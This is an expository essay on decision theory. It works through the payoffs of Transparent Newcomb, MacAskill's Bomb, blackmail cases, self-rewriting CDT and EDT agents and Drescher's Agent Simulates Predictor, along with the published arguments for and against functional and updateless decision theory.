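An agent that finds box B empty should now take both boxes. The forecast doesn't depend on what it would do there, so it has no reason to leave the $1,000. The conformist therefore beats the one-boxer by $1,000 × (1 − q), which is $10 at 99% accuracy, and the two-boxer beats the rebel by $1,000 × q. That leaves the conformist and the two-boxer. The conformist does better when:

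$1,000 + $999,000q > $1,001,000 − $1,000,000q

$1,999,000q > $1,000,000

q > 1000/1999, or about 0.50025

In ordinary Newcomb, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005. The transparent threshold is slightly lower because the agent can see when the predictor has wrongly left box B empty. The conformist then takes the $1,000, while a one-boxer facing a closed box gets nothing. The difference is tiny with the usual sums, but it grows with the prize in box A. If box A held $500,000, the threshold would be 75% with a closed box and about 67% with a transparent one.

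Above the threshold, the conformist's policy of one-boxing on full and two-boxing on empty is best at every level of accuracy, so an agent that adopts it has no reason to replace it as the predictor improves. The conformist's lead over the two-boxer is $1,999,000q − $1,000,000, which grows by almost $20,000 with each percentage point of accuracy and reaches $979,010 at q = 0.99. At q = 1 the one-boxer does as well as the conformist, because neither ever sees an empty box.

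Most of this holds even if the predictor is more accurate about some agents than others. Suppose it fills box B for 30% of the agents that would one-box on seeing it full and for 20% of those that would two-box. It is then wrong about most of the one-boxers, but the conformist still expects $300,700 and the two-boxer only $201,000. In general, the conformist does better as long as the two-boxer's chance of a full box is less than 99.9% of the conformist's.

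### The $1,000 left behind

At 99% accuracy, the conformist sees a full box 99 times in 100, and each time it leaves $1,000 that it could certainly have had. Before the agent sees the box, the expected cost of this policy is therefore $990. In return, the policy raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000.

An agent that sees the million might well reply that it already has the benefit, and that taking only one box would now just lose it $1,000. When the predictor errs, some agents do profit from acting on this reply. One two-boxer in a hundred finds a full box and leaves with $1,001,000. When the box is full, two-boxers get $1,000 more than conformists, and when it is empty, both get the same amount. Two-boxers still average $979,010 less, because nearly all of them find an empty box.

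Neal requires that, in a Newcomb problem, nothing the participant knows should change the probability of a correct forecast, given the act. The choice in front of a full box is therefore not a Newcomb problem by his conditions, because seeing the million makes that probability 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. The case for leaving the $1,000 has to come from the policy, and the obvious way to test it is to increase that amount.

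### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents a case called Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb, and an agent that takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to forecast its choice. She put a bomb in Left if she forecast Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she forecast Right, so there is a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life ahead, and will never again face anyone who predicts its choices.

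MacAskill doesn't state what the simulated agent saw. The case works as he intends if the simulation saw the bomb, so that the filling rule is:

Put a bomb in Left if and only if the agent would take Right on seeing a bomb in Left.

An agent that sees no bomb obviously takes Left for free, so only its response to a bomb is in question.

| On seeing a bomb | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
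| Take Left | no bomb, no loss | burns to death |
| Take Right | bomb, pays $100 | no bomb, no loss |

MacAskill doesn't assign a dollar value to death. Suppose it is as bad for the agent as losing $10 million. A policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of $10 million divided by a trillion trillion, a tiny fraction of a cent, while a policy of taking Right loses almost exactly $100. Taking Left is the better policy unless death is worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars. So an FDT agent that sees the bomb takes Left and burns to death, while CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100.

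MacAskill's argument against FDT runs as follows:

1. An agent that is certain what state the world is in, and what each act would yield, should choose the act with the highest utility. (MacAskill calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs.)
2. In Bomb, the agent is certain that taking Left means burning to death and that taking Right means losing $100.
3. Burning to death is worse than losing $100.
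4. So the agent should take Right.
5. An FDT agent takes Left, because it reasons that if its algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too and the box would be empty.
6. So FDT gives the wrong answer.

MacAskill anticipates the objection to step 2 that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything. He replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as its evidence, and that a version of the principle for near-certainty would also work.

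The argument relies mostly on Guaranteed Payoffs. Even without a bomb, this principle forbids one-boxing when the million is visible, however accurate the predictor is. It would also forbid the traveller in Parfit's Hitchhiker from paying the driver once he is safely in town. Anyone who accepts one-boxing in Transparent Newcomb has therefore already rejected step 1, and Bomb tests whether they will stand by that rejection.

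But in Transparent Newcomb, an updateless agent almost always gives up a small sum and gets a large one in return, whereas in Bomb it almost always saves a small sum but dies once in a trillion trillion times. Taking Left in Bomb also requires a far more accurate predictor. If death counts as a $10 million loss, taking Left is the better policy only if the predictor errs less than once in 100,001 times. A 99% accurate predictor would be good enough for Transparent Newcomb, but in Bomb an updateless agent facing that predictor would pay the $100.

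### Replies to Bomb

In a reply to MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski rejects Guaranteed Payoffs as a test. He thinks we should judge a decision theory by its expected utility under the prior probabilities that define the problem. In Bomb, agents who would take Left almost never meet a bomb. He says that objecting because the agent in the example has met one is like objecting to a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses.

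Demski adds a rule about what counts as a decision problem. Whoever states the problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction, and should judge agents by how they deal with the construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor and her error rate, so it covers all the agents that find Left empty as well as the rare one that finds a bomb there. A causal decision theorist sees no need for this rule, because CDT treats two agents with the same options and the same certain outcomes as facing the same decision, however they came to face it.

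MacAskill thinks that evaluating choices by the prior leads to absurd results in other cases. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. By the prior, he argues, they should still choose avocado. This argument overlooks that a policy can depend on what the agent observes. As Demski points out, the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like, which here is hummus. Choosing by the prior differs from ordinary updating only when what the agent would do after an observation affects more than what follows that observation, such as whether the agent meets a bomb at all.

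Another reply beneath the critique considers what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left, it would have taken Left. A real agent that then sees a bomb knows that the predictor has erred, and since its response to a bomb played no part in the forecast, an updateless agent takes Right like everyone else. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated. An agent that cares only about itself might reason that it has no reason to take Left in either case, because if it is the simulation, it will cease to exist as soon as it chooses, so its choice can't matter to it, and if it is real, taking Left will burn it.

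UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function is defined over whole histories of the world and doesn't mark anyone in them as "me". According to the reply, Bomb may therefore be a sound objection to UDT as a theory for human beings, but not as a theory for machines, since nobody has to build them with selfish values. Someone else answered that even a selfish person would want to commit to taking Left before opening their eyes. That seems right, but the person in Bomb has made no such commitment, and it isn't clear why they should act as if they had.

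Doubt about the predictor is another reason to distrust the intuition. A person who is inclined to take Left and then sees a bomb should sooner doubt the story about the predictor than believe that a trillion-trillion-to-one accident has happened. An updateless agent can include such doubts in its prior. If it gives even a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone planted the bomb regardless of the prediction, a policy of taking Left has an expected loss of about $1,000, so it takes Right and pays the $100. MacAskill is entitled to stipulate these doubts away, but few people can really believe the stipulation, and that may be part of why taking Left horrifies them.

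Defences of FDT more often restate the dependence between predictor and agent. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) tries to refute the charge that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem if the predictor and agent depend on the same decision procedure. Granting this dependence settles what an FDT agent will do in Bomb, but it doesn't show that the agent ought to evaluate its options as FDT does while it can see the bomb.

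### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Demski's standard, success by the prior, is related to an older argument. One-boxers foreseeably end up richer than two-boxers, so a one-boxer can ask, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Evidential decision theorists usually ask this of causal decision theorists. The philosopher David Lewis used the question as the title of a 1981 paper.

Greene uses transparent boxes to challenge both EDT and CDT, since EDT agents end up as poor as CDT agents once they can see inside. He concludes that EDT agents' wealth in the ordinary problem doesn't vindicate their theory, because the success doesn't generalise. He wants what he calls a success-first theory, which makes its followers rich in both versions and also does well in other cases.

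He compares decision theory to medical research. A pharmacologist varies a treatment, holds other things fixed and looks at the effect on a disease. A decision theorist can do the same in thought, but has to choose what to vary. If the theorist varies the act, everything that the act doesn't cause stays fixed, including the contents of box B. Taking both boxes then always yields $1,000 more, whether box B is open or closed. If the theorist varies the decision theory that the agent follows, the experiment has to start earlier, when the agent can still adopt one. The predictor then examines agents with different theories, and those who follow a one-boxing theory usually get the million.

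Greene thinks that most of the disagreement about Newcomb's problem is about which of these experiments matters. This would explain why the philosopher Frank Arntzenius could call people who one-box in front of visible money "insane", while they find their choice obvious. Greene prefers the experiment that varies the theory. He finds it odd that a rational agent should do worse than another agent with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. But if the forecast came before the agent was born, adopting a theory can't influence it, and Greene says that the experiment then measures the merits of whatever produced the agent. The predictor in MacAskill's Bomb is long dead, so Greene's argument may not support taking Left.

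The usual causalist answer is that one-boxers had better opportunities. Schwarz writes in *Why ain'cha rich?* that two-boxers grant that one-boxers tend to do better, but deny that this is because one-boxers choose better. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells likewise distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He then describes a new problem in which, he argues, a "why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT is sound.

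This answer is especially clear when the boxes are transparent. An agent that sees a full box B can take $1,001,000, while an agent that sees an empty one can take only $1,000. The two-boxer will say that a fair comparison puts both agents in front of the same boxes. The one-boxer can reply that what an agent would do on seeing a full box determines its chance of getting one, so the agent is partly responsible for the difference in opportunity.

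Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Erica holds that long-run riches are evidence of rationality if a person repeatedly faces the same choice and makes it the same way. Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people with different opportunities. With transparent boxes, the result depends on what stays the same from one round to the next. If box B is full in every round, taking both boxes earns an extra $1,000 each time. If the predictor makes a new forecast each round with 99% accuracy, the conformist earns an extra $979,010 per round on average. Comparing long-run riches doesn't settle the dispute, because people who disagree about Newcomb's problem also disagree about which of these long runs to look at.

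### Fair problems

A causalist can also repeat that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this claim explains very little by itself. It can explain why a theory that does badly elsewhere occasionally succeeds, but anyone who uses it against a new theory is assuming that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. They grant that paying agents according to their decision procedure is unfair, but see nothing unfair in paying them according to what they will predictably do.

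Greene more bluntly calls the charge false, and thinks causal decision theorists should simply accept that agents who are rational by their standard end up poorer here.

As a general test of fairness, he proposes that a problem be "theory-extensional", meaning that its conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the theory the agent follows. A problem in which a demon kills everyone who accepts CDT fails this test. The deaths are not evidence against CDT, just as a flu treatment isn't ineffective because someone poisoned the patients who took it. Newcomb's problem passes the test whether the boxes are open or closed.

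Yudkowsky and Soares use a narrower notion, calling a dilemma fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that dilemma. They claim that FDT does better than its rivals in all such cases. MacAskill objects that they can't define the class precisely. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the problem is the word "depends". If it includes evidential dependence, evidential decision theorists will claim the best record in fair problems. If it requires that nothing outside the agent's control affects the outcome, causalists will say that ordinary Newcomb is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. He doubts that FDT always comes out ahead on any neutral reading.

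The two notions of fairness differ on some cases, such as an inverted predictor that fills box B for agents that would take both boxes in Transparent Newcomb. This predictor responds only to a predicted act, so it passes Greene's test. But the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different dilemma, so Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude it.

Counting such cases can change what an updateless agent does. Suppose an agent knows that it will meet either the usual predictor or the inverted one, each infallible, and will be able to tell which it has met. Its response to a full box in the usual problem decides the contents of box B in both problems. One-boxing in the usual problem is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the usual predictor exceeds 1000/1999. This is the same as the accuracy threshold, because an inverted predictor fills the box exactly as a predictor that is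 always wrong would. An updateless agent that thought the two predictors equally likely would take both boxes in the usual problem. So the rule leads to one-boxing on a visible million only given a suitable prior about which predictors there are. Schwarz similarly objects to the assumption that one-boxers gain in Newcomb problems and lose nowhere else, and offers a case called Newcomb's Revenge against it.

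*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) makes a cruder version of the point about unfairness. It imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, to show that believers needn't be better off. A reader replied that one can invent such a world for any theory, which is why people call these problems unfair. The reader is right about the torturers, but the reply doesn't answer the case of the inverted predictor, which punishes an act rather than a belief.

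### Blackmail and inherited choices

Schwarz had refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later defended the theory in a philosophy journal, with new counterexamples to CDT and EDT.) Schwarz gives his own objections separately from his reasons as a referee, and begins with blackmail. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never face another blackmailer. The blackmailer is very good, though not perfect, at predicting who would pay. An FDT agent refuses, because agents that refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this "insane", because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

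A commenter replied in 2022 that FDT agents don't always refuse, since a small enough demand from a fallible blackmailer is worth paying. The calculation resembles the one for Bomb. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer misjudges someone, so that he threatens a fraction e of those who would refuse and 1 − e of those who would pay. If exposure costs $100,000 and the demand is $1, refusing is the better policy only when e is below 1 in 100,001. If the demand is $99,000, refusing is better when e is below about 49.7%. Schwarz accepts that the answer depends on the error rate, but points out that an FDT agent will still refuse to pay $1 to some very reliable blackmailer, which is enough for his objection.

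Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, but he disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Anyone who faces the blackmailer, or a visible million, gets more by following CDT. Another commenter objected that such situations are impossible, because a CDT agent never sees the million. That is true only if the predictor is perfect, and Schwarz had fallible predictors in mind. He says that CDT agents also do better when they see an empty box, but that is false under Drescher's rule, since an updateless agent who sees an empty box also takes both boxes.

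Schwarz also thinks FDT makes agents take too much into account. An FDT agent asks what would follow if FDT recommended an act, including what that would change about the choices of other people who may have followed FDT. In his case Procreation, someone knows that having children would make their life miserable, but they would rather be miserable than not exist. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent has none and lives well.

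Some replies say that the father can't have faced the same choice, because he needed an equally strong reason of his own to have children, and so did his father before him. Schwarz answers that the case only requires the agent to have reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. Another reply is that the comparison is unfair because the two agents have different options. A CDT agent in Procreation can have a good life by declining, while an FDT agent that would decline probably never exists. This may be correct, but it is an odd argument for a defender of FDT to make, because two-boxers use the same argument to explain why one-boxers are rich.

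If the aim is to build agents that prosper, Schwarz would rather change what they want. A CDT agent with enough pride to prefer mutual ruin to paying will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this won't threaten it. The same approach works for many prisoner's dilemmas, though Schwarz admits that his agent would still take both boxes in Transparent Newcomb. He accepts this because he thinks such situations practically never arise.

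### Which predictors share the agent's function

The formulas for q describe an FDT agent only if the forecast depends on the agent's decision function, and MacAskill argues that forecasts usually don't. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, or might have painted a box in the agent's favourite colour. An FDT agent should then take both boxes, as it would if the forecast were based on an inherited trait. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the intuition to one-box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

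Demski would take both boxes against some very weak methods of prediction. He also suggests that the link may be real but partial. If a tenth of Scots two-box because they read a certain fairy tale as children, then one of them who supposes that they reasoned differently should suppose the same of the others in that tenth. But this might change the predictor's view of Scots too little to justify one-boxing. This approach seems right, but it means that an FDT agent can't decide what to do from an accuracy of 99% alone.

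MacAskill extends this objection with the example of a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever an ordinary one prints none, and vice versa. It computes the negative of each sum if its users read the sign as we do, but the same sums as ours in a different notation if they read a minus sign as "positive". He thinks there is no further fact about which function it "really" computes, and so no fact about whether a predictor computes the agent's function. Demski grants that this is a serious challenge but thinks other theories face it too, since anyone who believes that minds are computations also needs facts about which computation a brain is running.

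MacAskill adds that FDT's answer can flip abruptly. If a brain condition both makes people one-box and puts money in the box directly, an FDT agent two-boxes. If someone looks at the condition and then fills the box, the agent may one-box. Somewhere between the simple mechanism and the predictor, then, a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's advice. Demski replies that any rule that maximises expected utility switches suddenly when one option edges past another. This covers the case where the link between the agent's choice and the money strengthens gradually, but it doesn't explain why having a person read off the condition should strengthen that link at all.

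### Right acts and right agents

MacAskill thinks we can keep what is attractive in FDT without accepting its verdict on Bomb. He proposes a view he calls global CDT, which evaluates acts, characters and decision procedures separately, each by its causal consequences. On this view, taking both boxes is the right act when the million is visible. It may still be right to become a person who would leave the $1,000, if becoming one can influence the prediction, even though such a person will sometimes perform the wrong act.

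Demski objects to this separation. A CDT agent that could choose the procedure it will use in later problems would often replace CDT with something closer to FDT, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. He takes this as a mark against CDT, since a theory of rational choice ought to recommend that agents follow it. MacAskill doesn't accept this requirement. He thinks the best procedure to follow depends on the world an agent lives in, and will in practice be a collection of rough rules that resembles none of the theories.

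*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to take the dispute out of decision theory. It treats the reason to take Left in a variant of Bomb as something like cooperation with one's past self, and claims that this leads to the same choices while sounding much less strange. This makes the motive easier to recognise, since people do keep promises after they have received the benefit. But a promise usually involves someone who made it or relied on it. The agent in Bomb never promised anything, and cooperating with its past self would mean burning to death to honour a plan that would have saved $100.

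## A predictor that holds an old copy of the agent

The agent in Bomb made no promise beforehand, but an agent that expects to meet a predictor could bind itself in advance. It could leave a $1,001 deposit with a friend, who keeps the money if the agent takes both boxes when box B is full. The agent would then end up with $999,999 if it took both boxes and $1,000,000 if it took only box B, so even a CDT agent would one-box after seeing the million. A program could get the same result by rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to one-boxing if they had advance notice of Transparent Newcomb. How much notice they need depends on which version of the agent the predictor examines.

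### Two timelines

Suppose the predictor follows Drescher's rule and is right 99% of the time. The agent can rewrite itself as a conformist, which one-boxes on a full box and two-boxes on an empty one. In the first timeline:

1. The agent may rewrite its code.
2. The predictor copies the code.
3. The predictor makes a forecast from the copy, and fills box B or leaves it empty.
4. The agent sees the boxes and chooses.

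In the second timeline, the predictor copies the agent's code before the agent has a chance to rewrite it. The predictor knows the agent will get this chance, so it works out what the copy would do if it had the same chance and then saw a full box. It fills box B if the copy would one-box.

In the first timeline, a CDT agent accepts the rewrite because it causes the predictor to examine a conformist. The agent would pay up to $979,010, which is how much more a conformist expects to earn than a two-boxer at this accuracy.

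In the second timeline, the rewrite has no effect on the copy, and so none on the boxes. If p is the probability that box B is full, the CDT agent calculates:

Rewrite: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Keep the old code: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Keeping the old code is better by $1,000 × p, so the agent declines. The copy declines for the same reason, and the predictor almost always leaves box B empty. An agent that foresees this will set p at 0.01, which means that the rewrite would cost it only $10 on average. But it still has no reason to pay even that. (If the predictor never errs, p is zero and the agent is indifferent. It would still refuse to become an unconditional one-boxer, since that would cost it the $1,000 in front of an empty box.)

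An updateless agent does not need to rewrite itself in either timeline. Its code already returns "one-box" for a full box, and the predictor's copy returns the same answer whether the predictor made the copy before or after the agent had a chance to rewrite itself. The agent expects $990,010 in both cases. This holds only if the agent was already updateless when the predictor copied it. If it followed CDT at that time and someone else converted it later, the copy runs a different function, and the converted agent should take both boxes.

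### The drift in what CDT optimises

Soares and Fallenstein make this argument to answer an objection to their own field. The objection is that if an intelligent program can improve itself, its programmers don't need to work out the right decision theory first, because the program could presumably find and fix the faults in its rule.

One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each player 1. A CDT agent may rewrite itself at time 1, someone duplicates it at time 2, each duplicate may rewrite itself at time 3, and the two play each other at time 4. At time 1 the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, since both duplicates will inherit the change. If it misses that chance, neither duplicate rewrites itself at time 3, because changing one doesn't affect the other. Both then defect, and each gets 1.

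The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but the point from which it traces the consequences of its acts changes. Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences together with its method for working out what each act would lead to, and they say that CDT's target drifts over time. A CDT agent that foresees the drift will want to stop it. At time t it will rewrite itself to do, from then on, whatever would have been best by the causal consequences as they stood at t. The rewritten agent does well against predictors that copy it after t, but it still takes both boxes against any predictor that copied it before t.

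This leaves the agent exposed to anyone who has its old code. In Retro Blackmail, a researcher known for honesty has the original source code of a wealthy trading program. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the program and the researcher $150 million each, unless the program pays $100 million. Being risk-averse, the researcher will release it only if confident that the program will pay. Before the researcher decides, the program can patch itself so that it would never pay. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to work out whether the program would patch itself.

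| | Original code would patch itself | Original code would not patch itself |
|---|---|---|
| Program patches itself | no virus, no loss | virus, loses $150 million |
| Program does not patch itself | no virus, no loss | virus, pays $100 million |

A CDT program can't affect which column it is in. Patching never helps the program and costs it an extra $50 million in the right-hand column, so it leaves itself unpatched. The researcher sees that the original code leads to this decision, releases the virus and collects the $100 million. A program that was sure of being in the right-hand column would even pay $49 million to avoid the patch. The result is the same if the program has the chance to patch itself before the researcher obtains the code, as long as the researcher obtains the original version.

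Choosing a policy in advance doesn't solve this by itself. An updateless version of CDT refuses to pay a blackmailer who studies its current code, because its policy affects what that blackmailer does. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher has a copy of the original code, which the agent's policy can't affect, so the agent pays. The updateless CDT agent that MacDermott and colleagues describe also takes both transparent boxes if the predictor uses an old copy, because its present policy can't influence the prediction. A UDT agent refuses to pay in Retro Blackmail without any patch, because it treats itself and the researcher's copy as running the same algorithm, so if it refuses, the copy refuses too.

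Retro Blackmail depends on a researcher who reads the old code and never checks the new. If the researcher could see whether the program had installed the patch, installing it would keep the virus away, and a CDT program would install it. This makes the case narrow, but a program can't choose which version of its code other people study.

### When an EDT agent has to commit

An EDT agent does better because it treats its own decision to rewrite as evidence about the copy. In the second timeline, the copy can also rewrite itself. If the agent accepts, the copy very probably would too, and box B is very probably full. So the EDT agent accepts the rewrite in both timelines.

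Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give a more extreme example, in which the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's genes at birth. Setting aside the possibility that the agent is itself a simulation, nothing a CDT agent does during its life can influence that forecast, so it never has a reason to commit to one-boxing. An EDT agent does have a reason, however late in life it learns about the problem.

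A CDT agent therefore has to commit before the predictor copies it, while an EDT agent can wait until just before it sees the boxes. An EDT agent that first learns of the problem after seeing the full box is too late, because deciding to rewrite itself is no longer evidence about what the box holds.

The EDT agent also needs the predictor to take the rewrite into account. Suppose the predictor instead works out what the old code would do in front of a full box. The old code would take both boxes. An agent that knows its own code can work this out, so it will expect an empty box whether or not it rewrites itself. An agent that was updateless from the start gets the million from this predictor too.

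Soares and Fallenstein mention only briefly that EDT is similarly unstable, but another of their cases, Evidential Blackmail, can illustrate this instability. A trading program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program wouldn't. The message explains this procedure.

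An EDT program that receives the message pays. Given that it has the message, paying means there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Before any message arrives, the expected losses of the two policies are:

Pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

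An EDT program that learned of the scheme in advance would therefore commit to refusing, even though EDT would recommend complying once the message arrived.

### Whether a rule should endorse itself

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Demski, expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They also object that binding oneself takes foresight and can cost money, while an FDT agent doesn't need to bind itself. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, are not persuaded and hold that being inconsistent over time can be rational.

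Like MacAskill, Schwarz separates the rational act from the rule that an engineer should build into an agent. He points out that the best rule to build depends on the environment. If someone gave FDT agents a choice between bad options and worse ones, and gave CDT agents excellent options, a sensible engineer wouldn't build an FDT agent.

An FDT agent about to enter that environment would have the same reason to rewrite itself. So probably no rule is one that its agents would keep in every environment, and a CDT agent's willingness to replace CDT in some of them doesn't by itself show that CDT is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude this environment as unfair, but then the case against CDT depends on a view about which environments should count.

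A more specific problem with CDT is that the agent's choice depends on when the predictor copied it. A CDT agent that rewrites itself at noon will afterwards one-box if the predictor copied it at 12:01 and two-box if the predictor copied it at 11:59, even if the two predictors are equally accurate and offer the same money. A causal decision theorist can say this is correct, because the rewrite affected only the later forecast. Someone who doubts that causal influence is what matters will find the difference arbitrary. The example probably won't change either one's mind, but it undermines the hope that a program built on CDT would correct itself by becoming updateless.

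The engineer is in a better position than the program, because the engineer writes the code before anyone can copy it. Soares and Fallenstein note that, under CDT, an agent that is being blackmailed should pay, but people who build agents should build ones that refuse. So a causal decision theorist who expects others to obtain early versions of a program has a causal reason to make it updateless from the start.

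### An agent that may be the simulation

A CDT agent can one-box without any commitment if it thinks, as in Neal's argument, that it may be the simulation whose choice decides what goes into the box. Cooper and colleagues calculate that an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated gains $499,500 on average by one-boxing in the ordinary problem. They ask which beliefs of this kind would make CDT agree with the best advance policy in general.

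One of their examples is a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It flips a coin before forecasting. On heads, it fills the closed box B with 50% probability. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. An agent in this situation could be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation after tails. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities to such possibilities. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 50% and split it evenly between the two tails possibilities, so the chance of being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" give each of the three possibilities 1/3.

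With the usual sums, the thirder and the halfer both one-box, but they can disagree if box A holds more. The best advance policy is to one-box when box A holds less than $500,000. For a thirder, one-boxing is worth 1/3 × $1,000,000 and costs 2/3 of what is in box A, so the thirder switches to two-boxing at $500,000. For a halfer, the fractions are 1/4 and 3/4, so the halfer switches at about $333,000. With $400,000 in box A, the halfer takes both boxes and does worse on average than the thirder.

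The general version of thirding assigns each position a probability proportional to the expected number of copies of the agent in it. Cooper and colleagues extend their approach to agents that make different observations, as transparent boxes require. Suppose an infallible predictor simulates the agent seeing a full box. If the agent expects to one-box, then one simulated agent and one real agent will see a full box, so it assigns a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation, far more than the 0.1% needed to make one-boxing worthwhile. If the agent expects to two-box, the real agent never sees a full box, so an agent that sees one should conclude that it is the simulation, which gives it a strong reason to one-box.

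The same reasoning could lead a CDT program to accept the patch in Retro Blackmail. Suppose the program expects to leave itself unpatched and pay. Patching would save the real program $100 million if the program making the choice is the researcher's simulation, and would cost $50 million if it is real. It should therefore accept the patch if it puts the chance of being the simulation above 1/3.

Besides having the right probabilities, the agent has to care about the real agent's money even if it is the simulation. It may also need a further reason to settle on the best policy. Cooper and colleagues use a version of CDT that accepts any "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to deviate. They prove that the best advance policy is ratifiable if the predictions and other agents' choices vary smoothly with the agent's own policy.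 Other policies can be ratifiable too. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons similarly but not identically, three policies qualify. The agent can cooperate with a probability of about 88%, which is the best policy, or about 36%, which is the worst of all, or it can always defect.

Even this guarantee can fail if the dependence has sudden jumps, as when a predictor treats an agent with the slightest chance of two-boxing quite differently from one that is certain to one-box. Cooper and colleagues prove that there is a problem with a jump in which CDT does not accept the best policy under any reasonable beliefs about where the agent is. They call beliefs reasonable, roughly, if the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy that might exist and gives no weight to situations that have no chance of arising.

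A further difficulty is that the agent may be able to tell it isn't the old copy. If the predictor copied it ten years ago and didn't simulate the years since, the agent has memories that no simulation would have. Cooper and colleagues discuss a similar problem with twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear different-coloured shoes. If each twin sees its own shoes and rules out being the other, CDT tells both to defect. Their approach therefore lets an agent give some probability to being something whose observations don't match its own. They also suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction that involves no simulation, on the ground that only the prediction's behaviour matters. This would extend the causal argument to a predictor that only proves theorems about the agent's code. But an agent that remembers the past ten years would have to consider it possible that it is a program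 that never lived through them.

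## Agent Simulates Predictor: Drescher's argument

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent learns the forecast by looking into a glass box. In Agent Simulates Predictor, box B is closed again, but the agent has a faster computer than the predictor has and can find out what the box holds by repeating the predictor's calculation.

Gary Drescher proposed the problem in April 2010. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, published it with Drescher's permission in a May 2011 LessWrong post, *Example decision theory problem*. Drescher commented that Wei Dai and others had already discussed prisoner's dilemmas with a similar difficulty, and that he had distilled these into a Newcomb problem.

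### The argument

Drescher's predictor doesn't simulate the agent in detail. It relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor in full. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the predictor's calculation and learns the forecast.
2. The agent now gives that forecast, whichever it is, a probability of 1.
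3. A probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever one conditions on. So the agent gives the forecast the same probability whether it supposes that it one-boxes or that it two-boxes.
4. Since the contents of box B are then the same under both suppositions, two-boxing looks exactly $1,000 better, and the agent takes both boxes.
5. The predictor knows that the agent runs UDT and will simulate it. It can follow steps 1 to 4 in general terms without running the agent, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves box B empty.

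The agent's simulation correctly shows a forecast of two-boxing, the agent takes both boxes, and it leaves with $1,000.

Suppose the same agent had a computer too slow to finish the predictor's calculation. It would be unsure of the forecast but would expect it to match its choice, as in the ordinary problem, so it would one-box. The predictor could work this out from the same kind of general facts, and the agent would get $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than it gets with the faster computer.

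The agent can't solve the problem by leaving the fast computer idle, because UDT, as Drescher describes it, uses its computing power before it compares its options, and the predictor reasons about what the agent's decision theory will do with that power. Drescher concludes that the agent would do better with a different decision theory, one that doesn't two-box here and that the predictor can *deduce* doesn't two-box. The predictor must be able to deduce this because an agent that one-boxes for reasons too intricate for the predictor to follow may well find box B empty and leave with nothing.

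### Knowledge that comes from calculation

UDT was supposed to avoid this kind of problem, because an updateless agent's observations don't change how it ranks its policies.

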